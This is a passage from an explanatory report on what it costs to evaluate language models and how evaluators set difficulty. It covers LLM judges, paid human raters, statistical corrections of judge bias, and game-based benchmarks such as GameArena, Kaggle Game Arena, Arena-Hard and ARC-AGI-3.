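| Compare 6 models in pairs | 4,800 | $18 | $240 |
| Compare 100 models in pairs | 1,584,000 | $5,940 | $79,200 |

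By these estimates, a grade from Gemini 3.8 Flash costs 0.3 cents and a comparison just under 0.4. Rao and Callison-Burch actually paid a similar amount, about $20 for 5,003 verdicts from the same model, or 0.4 cents each. The same number of verdicts cost less than $2 from GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.3 cents from the classifier Jev. Gemini's cost roughly doubled at high reasoning effort, because a model's reasoning counts as written text. It fell by more than 40% when Gemini judged all the criteria for an answer in one call.

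Designers can also compare each model with a single fixed reference model instead of with every other model. This takes 320 calls per model, however many are on the list, so judging a hundred models with Claude Fable 5 would cost about $1,600. But two strong models may both beat a weak reference almost every time, and those results give little evidence of which is better.

MT-Bench's fixed cost includes writing the questions and checking the judge against people. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters the equivalent of 50 cents a vote, so 3,355 votes cost about $1,700. That is more than twice what it would cost to grade a hundred models with Claude Fable 5. A team that changes its judge should pay for such a check again.

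### Paying people to play

Hu and colleagues paid GameArena's players $8 an hour. They report the number of rounds in a game but not how long a session took, so the cost of a session has to be estimated. Akinator averaged about 17 rounds, Taboo 3.4 and Bluffing 6. This estimate assumes that a round took 20 seconds in Akinator, where players only pick an answer, and a minute in the other two games, where they have to write. A session would then last about five minutes on average and cost 67 cents, and all 2,240 sessions would cost $1,500. If players needed twice as long, the total would be $3,000.

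This figure leaves out the recruiting company's fee and the model calls. The games took about 20,000 calls, one for each turn a model played, and replaying them took nearly as many again. At 1 cent a call, that adds about $400.

Human evaluation is also hard to extend to new models. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts assessed models on decisions that executives face, notes that a second group of evaluators would produce different numbers. As the original experts become unavailable, adding newer models eventually requires repeating the whole study. A model judge is easier to reuse, but only while its developer still offers it.

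### Useful sessions and unpaid visitors

Hu and colleagues argue that games waste less data than voting. In one week of August and September 2024, they counted 86.9% of GameArena's sessions as useful, compared with 4% of Chatbot Arena's conversations. They counted a GameArena session as useful if the player finished the game and reported the result, and a Chatbot Arena conversation as useful if it included at least one vote, including a vote for a tie or "both are bad".

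The comparison doesn't show that games caused the difference. GameArena paid its players, while Arena's visitors had no obligation to vote, and many probably came for free access to good models. The 4% may also include chats with a single model, where there is nothing to vote on. Arena's own totals from mid-2026, 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, suggest a rate closer to 12%.

"Useful" also means something different on each site. A game of Taboo that Mistral won without making a guess counts as useful, although it provides almost no evidence about Mistral's reasoning. An Arena vote compares two models, while a GameArena session tests one.

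An unused conversation is also much cheaper than an unused session, because the visitor isn't paid. If output costs $25 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs 1.25 cents and a conversation with two answers costs 2.5 cents. If 4% of conversations produce a vote, each vote takes 25 conversations and costs about 63 cents. At 12%, it costs about 21 cents. A useful GameArena session costs about 77 cents in wages alone, if the 67-cent estimate is right and the team also pays for the 13% of sessions that are unusable. So GameArena's data isn't cheaper, even though a much larger share of it is useful.

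A fairer test would pay the same people to use both sites and count the usable verdicts per hour. Hu and colleagues recruited 100 people to try both, but collected their ratings of the sites on five-point scales instead. Before giving these ratings, each participant played at least three rounds of a randomly assigned game. On Chatbot Arena, they compared two models' answers to their own questions or to samples from MT-Bench.

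| Response | GameArena | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed it | More than 70% | 45% |
| Satisfied with the experience | More than 80% | Less than 40% |
| Would like to take part often | More than half | Answers spread evenly over the scale |

With 100 people, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the gaps are too large to be luck. But the setting probably favored the games. Arena's usual visitors have a question they want answered, whereas someone recruited for a study may have to invent or borrow one. The participants were also paid, so their answers don't show that they would come back unpaid.

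Players' wages are probably GameArena's largest running cost. Hu and colleagues place GameArena in the tradition of "games with a purpose", which gather useful data while people play for fun. If enough people played unpaid, each session would cost only as much as its model calls.

### Games without wages

clembench shows how cheap a game can be when models fill every seat. According to Schlangen and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters completes all 817 text games in about 360 minutes on two A100 chips, a type of processor common in AI work. That is 12 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the whole test costs $24, or 3 cents a game. The separate collection of 560 games with images takes a 40-billion-parameter model 350 minutes on one chip, or about $12.

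Schlangen and colleagues say a simple new game takes as little as two to three hours to build, because the software already handles the messages, records and scores. Since each model usually plays with a copy of itself, the others don't have to play again when a model is added. On a voting site, collecting votes has no natural end, because the ratings keep getting steadier as long as votes come in.

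Tournaments cost more because every model plays every other. In Kaggle Game Arena, a new model would play 440 chess games against the 11 existing models and 200,000 poker hands against ten opponents.

Poker is especially costly because at every decision a model rereads all earlier hands in its 100-hand episode. Suppose a hand takes 300 tokens to describe and each model makes two decisions per hand. Over one episode, a model then reads

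$$2 \times 300 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 99) \approx 3 \text{ million tokens}$$

of history. The new model's 2,000 episodes come to about 6 billion tokens. That would cost $4,500 at Gemini 3.8 Flash's price and $60,000 at Claude Fable 5's, although companies often give large discounts for text a model has recently read. The opponents have to read about as much again. Episodes of 50 hands would roughly halve the cost, but the models would have less time to learn each other's habits.

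The table gives rough costs of adding one model to each system, under the same assumptions. The ranges for MT-Bench and poker run from the cost at Gemini 3.8 Flash's prices to the cost at Claude Fable 5's.

| System | New material | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, single grades | 160 grades | $0.50 to $6.40 |
| MT-Bench, compared with 100 other models | 32,000 calls | $120 to $1,600 |
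| clembench, text games | 817 games | $24 |
| GameArena, three games | About 450 sessions | $300 in wages |
| Arena | At least 1,000 votes | $210 to $630 for the answers |
| Kaggle poker | 200,000 hands | $4,500 to $60,000 before discounts, for the new model's reading |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues plot the cost of playing against each model's score. In Werewolf, only three models offered the best performance for their price: Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, in order of increasing cost. Gemini 3 Flash was much stronger than Grok and cost only slightly more. In poker, different models offered the best value.

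They also acknowledge that giving every pair the same number of games is inefficient. In chess, Gemini 3 Pro led DeepSeek V3.2 by 1,325 rating points, which implies an expected score of 99.95%, so most of their 40 games added little information. Its lead over Gemini 3 Flash was 28 points, which implies an expected score of 54%. Confirming a lead that small would take about 600 games if none were draws. A scheduler like Lanctot's, which spends fewer games on lopsided matches, would get more precision for the same money.

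### The price of precision

The same arithmetic applies to votes. If the true share of votes for the better model is $0.5 + d$, the 95% margin of error shrinks to the size of the lead $d$ after about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{d^2} \approx \frac{0.96}{d^2}$$

votes. Telling 55% from 50% therefore takes 384 votes, or roughly 400. Even then, the study would detect the lead only about half the time, because chance pushes the result below 55% as often as above it. An 80% chance of detection takes about twice as many votes. The last column prices the smaller number of votes at MT-Bench's rate of 50 cents each.

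| Share for the better model | Elo gap | Votes for a margin equal to the lead | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting it | Cost of the smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 96 | 196 | $48 |
| 55% | 35 | 384 | 784 | $192 |
| 52% | 14 | 2,400 | 4,900 | $1,200 |
| 51% | 7 | 9,600 | 19,600 | $4,800 |
| 50.3% | 2 | 116,000 | 237,000 | $58,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. The last row is close to the situation at the top of Arena in the first week of September 2026. IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points (±5) after 27,189 votes, while a version of Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 (±4) after 72,099. Settling their order would take about 116,000 direct votes between them, more than the two had received in all their battles combined.

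Gemini 3.8 Flash could compare 116,000 pairs of answers in both orders for about $870. This would establish which model the judge preferred, but a slight bias in the judge could easily outweigh a two-point gap between the models. The answers would also need to come from many different prompts, because rejudging the same MT-Bench answers would not make its 80 questions more representative.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

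A mixed design uses a model for most of the verdicts and people to measure its error. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge rates a large set of answers, and people rate a small sample that the judge has rated too. The average difference on the small sample then corrects the judge's average on the large one:

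$$\text{corrected average} = \bar{J}_N + \left(\bar{H}_n - \bar{J}_n\right)$$

Here $\bar{J}_N$ is the judge's average rating on the large set of $N$ items, and $\bar{H}_n$ and $\bar{J}_n$ are the people's and the judge's average ratings, respectively, on the $n$ items that both rated.

Suppose a judge prefers model X in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On a separate random sample of 500, people choose X 4 percentage points less often than the judge does, so the corrected figure is 56%. The correction is itself uncertain because it comes from only 500 comparisons. The squared standard error of the result is

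$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(H-J)}{n}$$

If people and the judge agree on 85% of comparisons, the difference $H-J$ is zero in those and 1 or −1 in the other 15%. Its variance is $0.15 - 0.04^2$, or 0.148. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.148}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. The 500 human votes alone would give 2.2 points, and reaching 1.8 without a judge would take about 770 votes. The 10,000 model verdicts are therefore worth about 270 human ones. Even an unlimited number would raise the total only to about 830, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction.

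A poor judge can make the result worse than ignoring it. At 70% agreement, which is about what GPT-4 reached on evenly matched models in MT-Bench, the 500 votes do the work of only 400. The remedy is to give the judge's verdicts less weight:

$$\bar{H}_n + \lambda\left(\bar{J}_N - \bar{J}_n\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the simple correction, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, the best weight makes $n$ human votes worth

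$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Agreement | Value of 500 votes, simple correction | Value of 500 votes, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 400 | 580 |
| 85% | 770 | 930 |
| 95% | 2,040 | 2,200 |

Whether the correction saves money depends on the judge's price. Judging 10,000 pairs in both orders costs $75 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. At 85% agreement and the best weight, this replaces about 430 human votes, which would cost $215. Claude Fable 5 would cost $1,000, so at the same agreement it would be cheaper to pay more people. The correction is most useful when the judge is cheap and accurate, or when suitable raters are hard to find.

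*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this method with an older approach that models the judge's mistakes explicitly. In the example, the judge chooses X in about 90% of the comparisons where people do, and in about 22% of those where people prefer Y. If $p$ is the share in which people prefer X, then

$$0.60 = 0.90\,p + 0.22\,(1-p)$$

which again gives about 56%. This approach requires estimates of both error rates, while prediction-powered inference needs only the average difference.

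In either case, the human sample must resemble the comparisons that need correcting. An error rate measured on one pair of models may be wrong for another, especially if the judge favors one model's style. The safest design uses a new sample for each pair or model, so human work again grows with the leaderboard. At 500 votes each, a hundred models would need 50,000 votes, or $25,000. The correction also builds in the raters' preferences, such as a liking for long answers.

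Some methods are designed to work without human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates error rates from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect raters. This requires the raters' errors to be independent after adjusting for measured features, such as an item's difficulty. The paper recommends human labels when researchers can get them and independence is doubtful. Independence is often doubtful with LLM judges because they often repeat one another's mistakes.

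Correcting for a judge's bias can also help find the best few candidates. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a Llama judge with a budget of 120 comparisons found 50% of the true top candidates. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised this only to 51%, because it refined a ranking that was already biased. Choosing them this way and also modeling the judge's bias raised it to 76%. For most levels of accuracy, correcting the cheaper Llama judge cost less than using a leading one. But the leading judge found all the top candidates for about 42 cents, so paying for the better judge may be simplest for a small ranking like this one.

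### When the judge is no better than the model

People most want to evaluate the newest models, but there may be no stronger judge for them. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by more than half.

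For example, suppose a model answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. The judge also gets 90% right, and it accepts an answer if it matches its own. In the best case, they never get the same question wrong. The judge then rejects the 10% of the model's answers that are wrong and another 10% that are right but conflict with the judge's own mistakes, so half of its rejections are errors. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so 500 human labels combined with any number of the judge's verdicts estimate the model's accuracy no more precisely than 900 human labels would alone.

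If the judge and the model are both right with probability $a$, the labels in this example are equivalent to at most $2a$ times as many, which is always less than double. Shared mistakes reduce the benefit further. If half of the judge's errors fall on questions that the model also gets wrong, the 500 labels are equivalent to only about 620. Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in their own experiments than the theoretical limit.

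The limit doesn't apply when a strong judge evaluates weaker models. Far fewer labels can be enough in that case, as the 95% row of the table shows. The limit also applies to the number of labels, not their price, so saving a third of them is still worthwhile if each one takes an hour of a surgeon's time.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

People can judge the cases on which the model is least certain instead of a random sample. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that starts with a cheap judge, passes a comparison to a stronger one when the first is uncertain, and gives no verdict if the strongest judge is also uncertain.

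The system needs a good measure of certainty. Jung and colleagues found that models were overconfident, whether confidence was measured by their stated estimates or by the probability they assigned to their verdicts. They therefore prompted each judge five times, each time with sample verdicts from a different person, and averaged the results. If the five simulated raters disagree, confidence is low. For GPT-4, this halved the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement with people, but the method requires five times as many calls.

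The program uses a small set of human verdicts to set the confidence threshold for keeping a case. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, each time calculating a cautious upper estimate of how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases it would keep. If they disagree on 10 of 200 cases, for example, the observed rate is 5%, but the upper estimate is almost 8%. The program stops lowering the threshold before this estimate exceeds the chosen limit.

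In one test on summaries of online posts, the target was 90% agreement with people. The researchers repeated the test 1,000 times, each with a different random sample of 500 human verdicts. GPT-4 never reached the target when it judged every comparison. The new system reached it in 90.8% of the runs but judged only 55.7% of the comparisons. On data from Chatbot Arena, it judged 79.1% of the comparisons with more than 80% agreement. The two cheaper models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, made 88.1% of those verdicts.

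Leaving out the other 20.9% would have much the same effect as leaving out ties, because the remaining comparisons would be easier than average. If people judged that 20.9% instead, a million comparisons would require 209,000 human judgments, which would cost about $104,500 at 50 cents each. Prediction-powered inference could estimate the overall win rate from a few hundred human votes, whether the judge had rated ten thousand comparisons or a million. Sending comparisons to people makes more sense when each verdict matters, for example when a company uses it to decide whether a customer sees an answer.

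Escalating uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge saves money but adds little accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch tested systems in which Jev judged everything and passed its uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge. On seven of nine datasets, such a system matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. But these systems were never more than 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen after seeing the right answers, because LLM judges tend to make the same errors that Jev makes with confidence.

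People are more likely to catch such errors, but escalation sends them only the uncertain cases and accepts the confident ones without review. People should therefore also check a few hundred randomly chosen confident verdicts, at about 50 cents each.

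## Who sets the difficulty, and how precisely

A cheap and accurate judge is of little use if every model passes the test or every model fails it. Designers can adjust difficulty by choosing the questions, changing the rules of a game or changing the strength of the opponent. Some of these methods control difficulty more precisely than others, and some remain useful for longer as models improve.

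### Choosing the questions

Zheng and colleagues set MT-Bench's difficulty in 2023, when they wrote its 80 questions. Because the questions don't change, scores from different years are comparable as long as the judge stays the same. But GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 at the start, which left later models little room to score higher, and by April 2024 the test hardly separated the leading ones. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared 20 leading models in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, and MT-Bench could separate only 43 of the 190 pairs (22.6%).

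On Arena, visitors choose the questions, so the difficulty depends on what they ask. Some type only "hi", which any chatbot can answer. Li and colleagues built a test called Arena-Hard by selecting demanding prompts from visitors. They started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. A program then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics.

GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: being specific, having several parts, relating to the real world, and requiring knowledge of a field, problem-solving, creativity and technical accuracy. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. They then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, and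 flirty text messages scored low. The filtering cost about $500, while the expert-written science test GPQA cost more than $120,000 for a similar number of questions.

The filter counts features that tend to make a prompt demanding, and it favors technical subjects. It doesn't measure how hard a prompt is for people, and even the check on GPT-4 Turbo's scoring used labels from three other models. However, Li and colleagues also tested 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7 on three pairs of models, and the gap between the models in a pair widened as the score rose.

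To measure separation, they resampled each test's verdicts 100 times and calculated a 95% confidence interval for every model's score. Two models count as separated if their intervals don't overlap. This is stricter than the usual significance test. When two equally wide intervals just touch, the scores differ by about 2.8 standard errors, while the usual threshold is 1.96.

Li and colleagues also applied the filter to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and compared the filtered prompts with randomly chosen ones from the same collection.

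| Test | Prompts | Pairs separated | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | 22.6% | 0.899 |
| WildChat, random | 250 | 75.6% | 0.455 |
| WildChat, filtered | 250 | 86.7% | 0.915 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 87.4% | 0.932 |

The WildChat percentages are consistent with a comparison of ten models, or 45 pairs, so they aren't strictly comparable with the other two rows. If so, the filter raised the number of separated pairs only from 34 to 39. Much of Arena-Hard's advantage over MT-Bench therefore probably comes from having more prompts and from a judge that compares answers directly instead of marking them out of 10. The filter had a much larger effect on the order of the models. Random prompts separated most pairs but ranked the models in an order that matched human votes poorly.

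Separation is also weak evidence that the judge is right. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as Arena-Hard's judge, the test still separated 83.7% of pairs, but its correlation with Arena fell from 0.932 to 0.770. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 as judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second on Arena-Hard, although Arena's voters ranked it fourth. A panel of three smaller models came closer to the voters' ranking.

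Arena-Hard has a ceiling too, because every model competes against the same baseline, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Suppose one new model beats the baseline in 97% of comparisons and another in 98%. They are 72 Elo points apart, but with 500 prompts, a difference of one percentage point is no larger than its standard error. For models about as good as the baseline, the same 72 points would separate win rates of about 50% and 60%. The designers can switch to a stronger baseline or filter newer prompts, but then the new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

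### Setting a budget of questions

The effect of a game's rules is sometimes possible to calculate. Hu and colleagues allow the model 20 turns in Akinator and at most five questions in Bluffing. If every answer in Akinator ruled out exactly half of the remaining objects, 20 questions could distinguish

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

objects. Since a guess also uses up a turn, the model really has 19 questions and one guess, which halves the number.

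The models' questions were much less even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average disparity ratio of 0.57 corresponds to a split of 78.5% to 21.5%. The information from such a question, measured in bits, is

$$-0.785\log_2 0.785 - 0.215\log_2 0.215 \approx 0.75$$

A question that splits the remaining objects exactly in half gives one bit. Twenty questions at 0.75 bits each give about 15 bits, enough to distinguish some 33,000 objects. The table shows how the number of objects changes with the question limit.

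| Questions allowed | Objects, with perfect halvings | Objects, with splits of 78.5% to 21.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 180 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 33,000 |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 450,000 |

The last column is optimistic, because a mixture of good and bad questions gives less information than the average ratio suggests. If half the questions had a ratio of 0.14 and the other half a ratio of 1, the average would still be 0.57, but 20 questions could distinguish only about 930 objects. The splits were also measured on the model's own list of guesses, which usually didn't contain the secret. However, players can choose among five answers, including "probably yes" and "don't know", so an answer can in principle carry more than one bit.

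A limit on questions sets the difficulty precisely only if the designers also control what the secret can be. They do in Taboo, where the system assigns the word, but in Akinator the players think of the object themselves. One player may choose a dog and another a pool float, and the same limit applies to both. If the system drew the object from a list of 1,000, ten questions that each halved the list would be enough, while a model whose questions split the list as measured would need 13 or 14. The designers could then choose a limit that a good questioner could meet and a poor one couldn't.

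Designers can test a rule when nobody can calculate its effect on the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested their changes to Werewolf in stages, with Gemini 3 Pro playing 500 games against itself at each stage.

| Rules | Village wins |
|---|---|
| Standard | 73.4% |
| The doctor can't protect themselves | 72.4% |
| Also, tied votes eliminate nobody and the order of speaking and voting is fixed | 60.6% |
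| Also, the order rotates and the doctor can't protect the same player twice in a row | 56.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so only the drop from 72.4% to 60.6% is clearly more than chance. Restricting the doctor's self-protection made almost no difference, though it looks like a serious handicap. The large drop followed two changes made together, so the test can't show which mattered more. The balance might also change with a model that plays the roles differently from Gemini.

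### People, rival models and chess engines

In a competitive game, the opponent's skill is part of the difficulty. GameArena's players surely differed in skill, and someone who has played Taboo many times probably asks trickier questions than a beginner. The site paired players with models at random, which was fair to the five models in the study. But a sixth model tested a year later would face different people, so its win rate would not be quite comparable with the others.

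Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues prefer rival models as opponents because these opponents get stronger as models improve, which prevents saturation. But the ratings are only relative. If DeepSeek V3.2, the zero point of Kaggle Game Arena's chess ratings, were removed and Claude Haiku 4.5 became the zero point, every rating would fall by 122 points although no model had changed. If all the models improved equally, the ratings wouldn't change at all. The designers acknowledge that results are hard to compare over time because models are added and retired.

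A chess engine at a set level plays equally well every year, so it can serve as a fixed standard for comparison. The Kaggle team had the models play Stockfish, a very strong free engine, at several reduced skill levels. They used reference ratings for those levels from CCRL, a rating list for chess programs, to estimate where each model would stand on that list.

Suppose a model scores 75% against a level rated 1,400 and 40% against one rated 1,700. The Elo formula puts the model 191 points above the weaker level, at 1,591, and 70 points below the stronger one, at 1,630. The two estimates agree fairly well, so its rating is about 1,600.

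The method is less reliable for models outside the engine's range. If a model loses all 40 games against the weakest level, it is probably at least 440 points weaker, but the gap could be 500 or 1,000. A weakened engine also makes different mistakes from a language model or a person, so the result isn't the rating the model would earn in a chess club. Werewolf has no comparable engine, since its players have to persuade one another.

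Stockfish can also be used to find where in a game the difficulty lies. The Kaggle team used it to estimate each side's chance of winning after every move. The models were about equal in the opening, and the gap between them grew in the middle of the game, so a test of only opening positions would probably not have distinguished them well.

### Measuring difficulty with human players

Human results help show whether a low score means that a model is weak or that the task is hard for everyone. Schlangen and colleagues report a study in which people played 10 to 15 rounds of each of four clembench games. In the drawing game, one player describes a picture that the other must reproduce. In the reference game, one player describes a picture so that the other can pick it out from several.

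| Game | People's average quality score |
|---|---|
| Wordle | 72 |
| Taboo | 80.5 |
| Drawing | 95.2 |
| Reference | 100 |

A score of 75 would be above the human average in Wordle but a poor result in the reference game. The scale leaves room for a model to outperform people by a wide margin in Wordle, but in the reference game a model can at best equal them. People averaged 86.9 over the four games, and the best model on the leaderboard at the time, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 82.2. GPT-5.4's later score of 91.8 in English comes from a larger set of games, so it can't be compared directly with the human average.

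### Using models to estimate difficulty for people

Testing every new task on people is expensive. Xiao and Yang (2024), in *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, asked whether models could at least identify which tasks people would find harder. They used 529 puzzles from Wordle, where players have six tries to guess a five-letter word and learn after each try which letters are right. The New York Times, which publishes the game, provides the average number of guesses people needed for each puzzle.

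GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 attempted each puzzle 20 times, with prompts that gave varying amounts of help. Xiao and Yang also ran a conventional program that plays almost perfectly. The correlation measures how closely each player's number of guesses followed the human average across puzzles.

| Player | Average guesses | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wordle-solving program | 3.55 | 0.075 |
| People | 3.97 | – |
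| GPT-4, reasoning step by step with expert strategies | 5.12 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 6.80 | 0.435 |
| GPT-4, given only the rules | 7.79 | 0.259 |
| GPT-3.5, given only the rules | 9.35 | 0.237 |

The program that played best was the worst predictor of how hard people found the puzzles. It eliminates words systematically, so an obscure word that people rarely think of may not be hard for it. The correlation may also be weak partly because the program played each puzzle once and probably needed three or four guesses for most of them, which leaves little variation to measure.

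The language models that played better were also better guides to difficulty, and Xiao and Yang recommend using the most capable model available. That advice may not hold for models that now play better than people, because a model close to perfect play could solve hard and easy puzzles with equal ease, as the solving program did.

Even the correlation of 0.624 accounts for only about 39% of the variation in human difficulty. This is enough to roughly rank a long list of puzzles, but not to predict how many guesses people will need for a particular one. Xiao and Yang also had to allow the models 12 guesses instead of six, because some failed most puzzles under the normal rules. They suggest having people play a few tasks to anchor the scale and using the model to place the others on it.

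Their second game was Slay the Spire, in which the player fights enemies with a deck of cards. They compared the health GPT-4 had left after fighting each boss with the share of human players who beat that boss. The correlation was 0.871 in the first part of the game and 0.710 in the second. The evidence for these correlations is much weaker than for the Wordle result, even though the figures look better. The published significance levels imply 60 fights in each part. At 20 fights per boss, that is only three bosses, which a random ranking would put in the right order one time in six.

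With a deck of average strength, the models won less than 5% of their fights, so nearly every boss would have looked equally hard. Xiao and Yang gave them a stronger deck, which raised their average win rate to 65%.

### Generating new games

Once models have mastered a set of games, designers need new ones. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, produced 100 by adapting popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. They started with 7,500 titles, kept those with high ratings and at least 10,000 reviews, and had a language model select games suited to a few minutes of play with a measurable score.

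Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simple version of each game. Automatic tests checked for bugs, and a person played the result and asked for changes an average of 4.7 times. The process took about 30 minutes per game. Players can also suggest new mechanics, which turns one game into several. Ying and colleagues keep 90% of the games private so that developers can't train models on them.

This pipeline makes new games quickly, but it doesn't set their difficulty in advance. Ying and colleagues measured it afterwards by having 106 people play ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models played the same games. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the program paused after every second of play to get their next moves. The best model reached 8.5% of the human median, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

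The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which gives great weight to failures. The program sets each game's human median to 100 and raises any model score below 1 to 1. A model that equaled the human median in two thirds of the games and failed completely in the rest would therefore score $100^{2/3}$, or about 22%. If the minimum were 0.1 instead of 1, the same model would score 10%.

The models failed almost completely in 30% to 40% of the games. If the best model scored the minimum in 35% of them, its average in the others was about 27% of the human median, so it could play most of the games, though far worse than people. The models were weakest in games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules. All seven belong to the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results don't show how current models would do.

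### How long ARC-AGI-3 stayed hard

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its 2026 test to be easy for people and hard for models. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of colored squares. The player gets no instructions and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from books helps little.

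Difficulty control was unusually thorough. Programs played up to a million random moves to check that nobody could win by luck beyond the first level, which was deliberately easy. Ten members of the public then tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

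The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. For each completed level, the designers rank the people who completed it by how few actions they used and take roughly the middle one as the baseline. If that person needed $h$ actions and the model $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap for models that do better than the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the program stops a model at five times the human number, because testing a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

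In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. A model would score about that if it completed only the first of five levels in every game and took 3.7 times as many actions as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

By November, scores were much higher. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's verified results for GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A model that completed every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline would score 70.3%. The first ARC test, from 2019, lasted about five years, while this one went from almost unsolved to a perfect score in eight months.

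GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by nearly 30 points, more than three times the gap between it and Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. The software around a model can thus affect the difficulty more than the choice between two leading models. *ARC-AGI-3* had already reported an extreme example, a game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a Duke University program that let it run code to search its earlier moves. In another game it scored 0% either way. The foundation therefore gives every model on its official leaderboard the same short prompt and no extra software.

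Secret questions don't guarantee lasting difficulty either. The foundation suspects that models learned the style of its two earlier tests from public examples or large numbers of similar puzzles. On one of those tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's color code, which the prompt didn't mention. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the 110 private games different from and harder than the 25 public ones. Scores alone can't show how much of the later improvement came from general ability and how much from practice on similar games.

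Replacing the games would be expensive because people would have to test the new ones. The foundation paid each of its 486 participants at least $115, or about $56,000 in total. That is more than $400 for each game in the final set, excluding bonuses and the designers' work.
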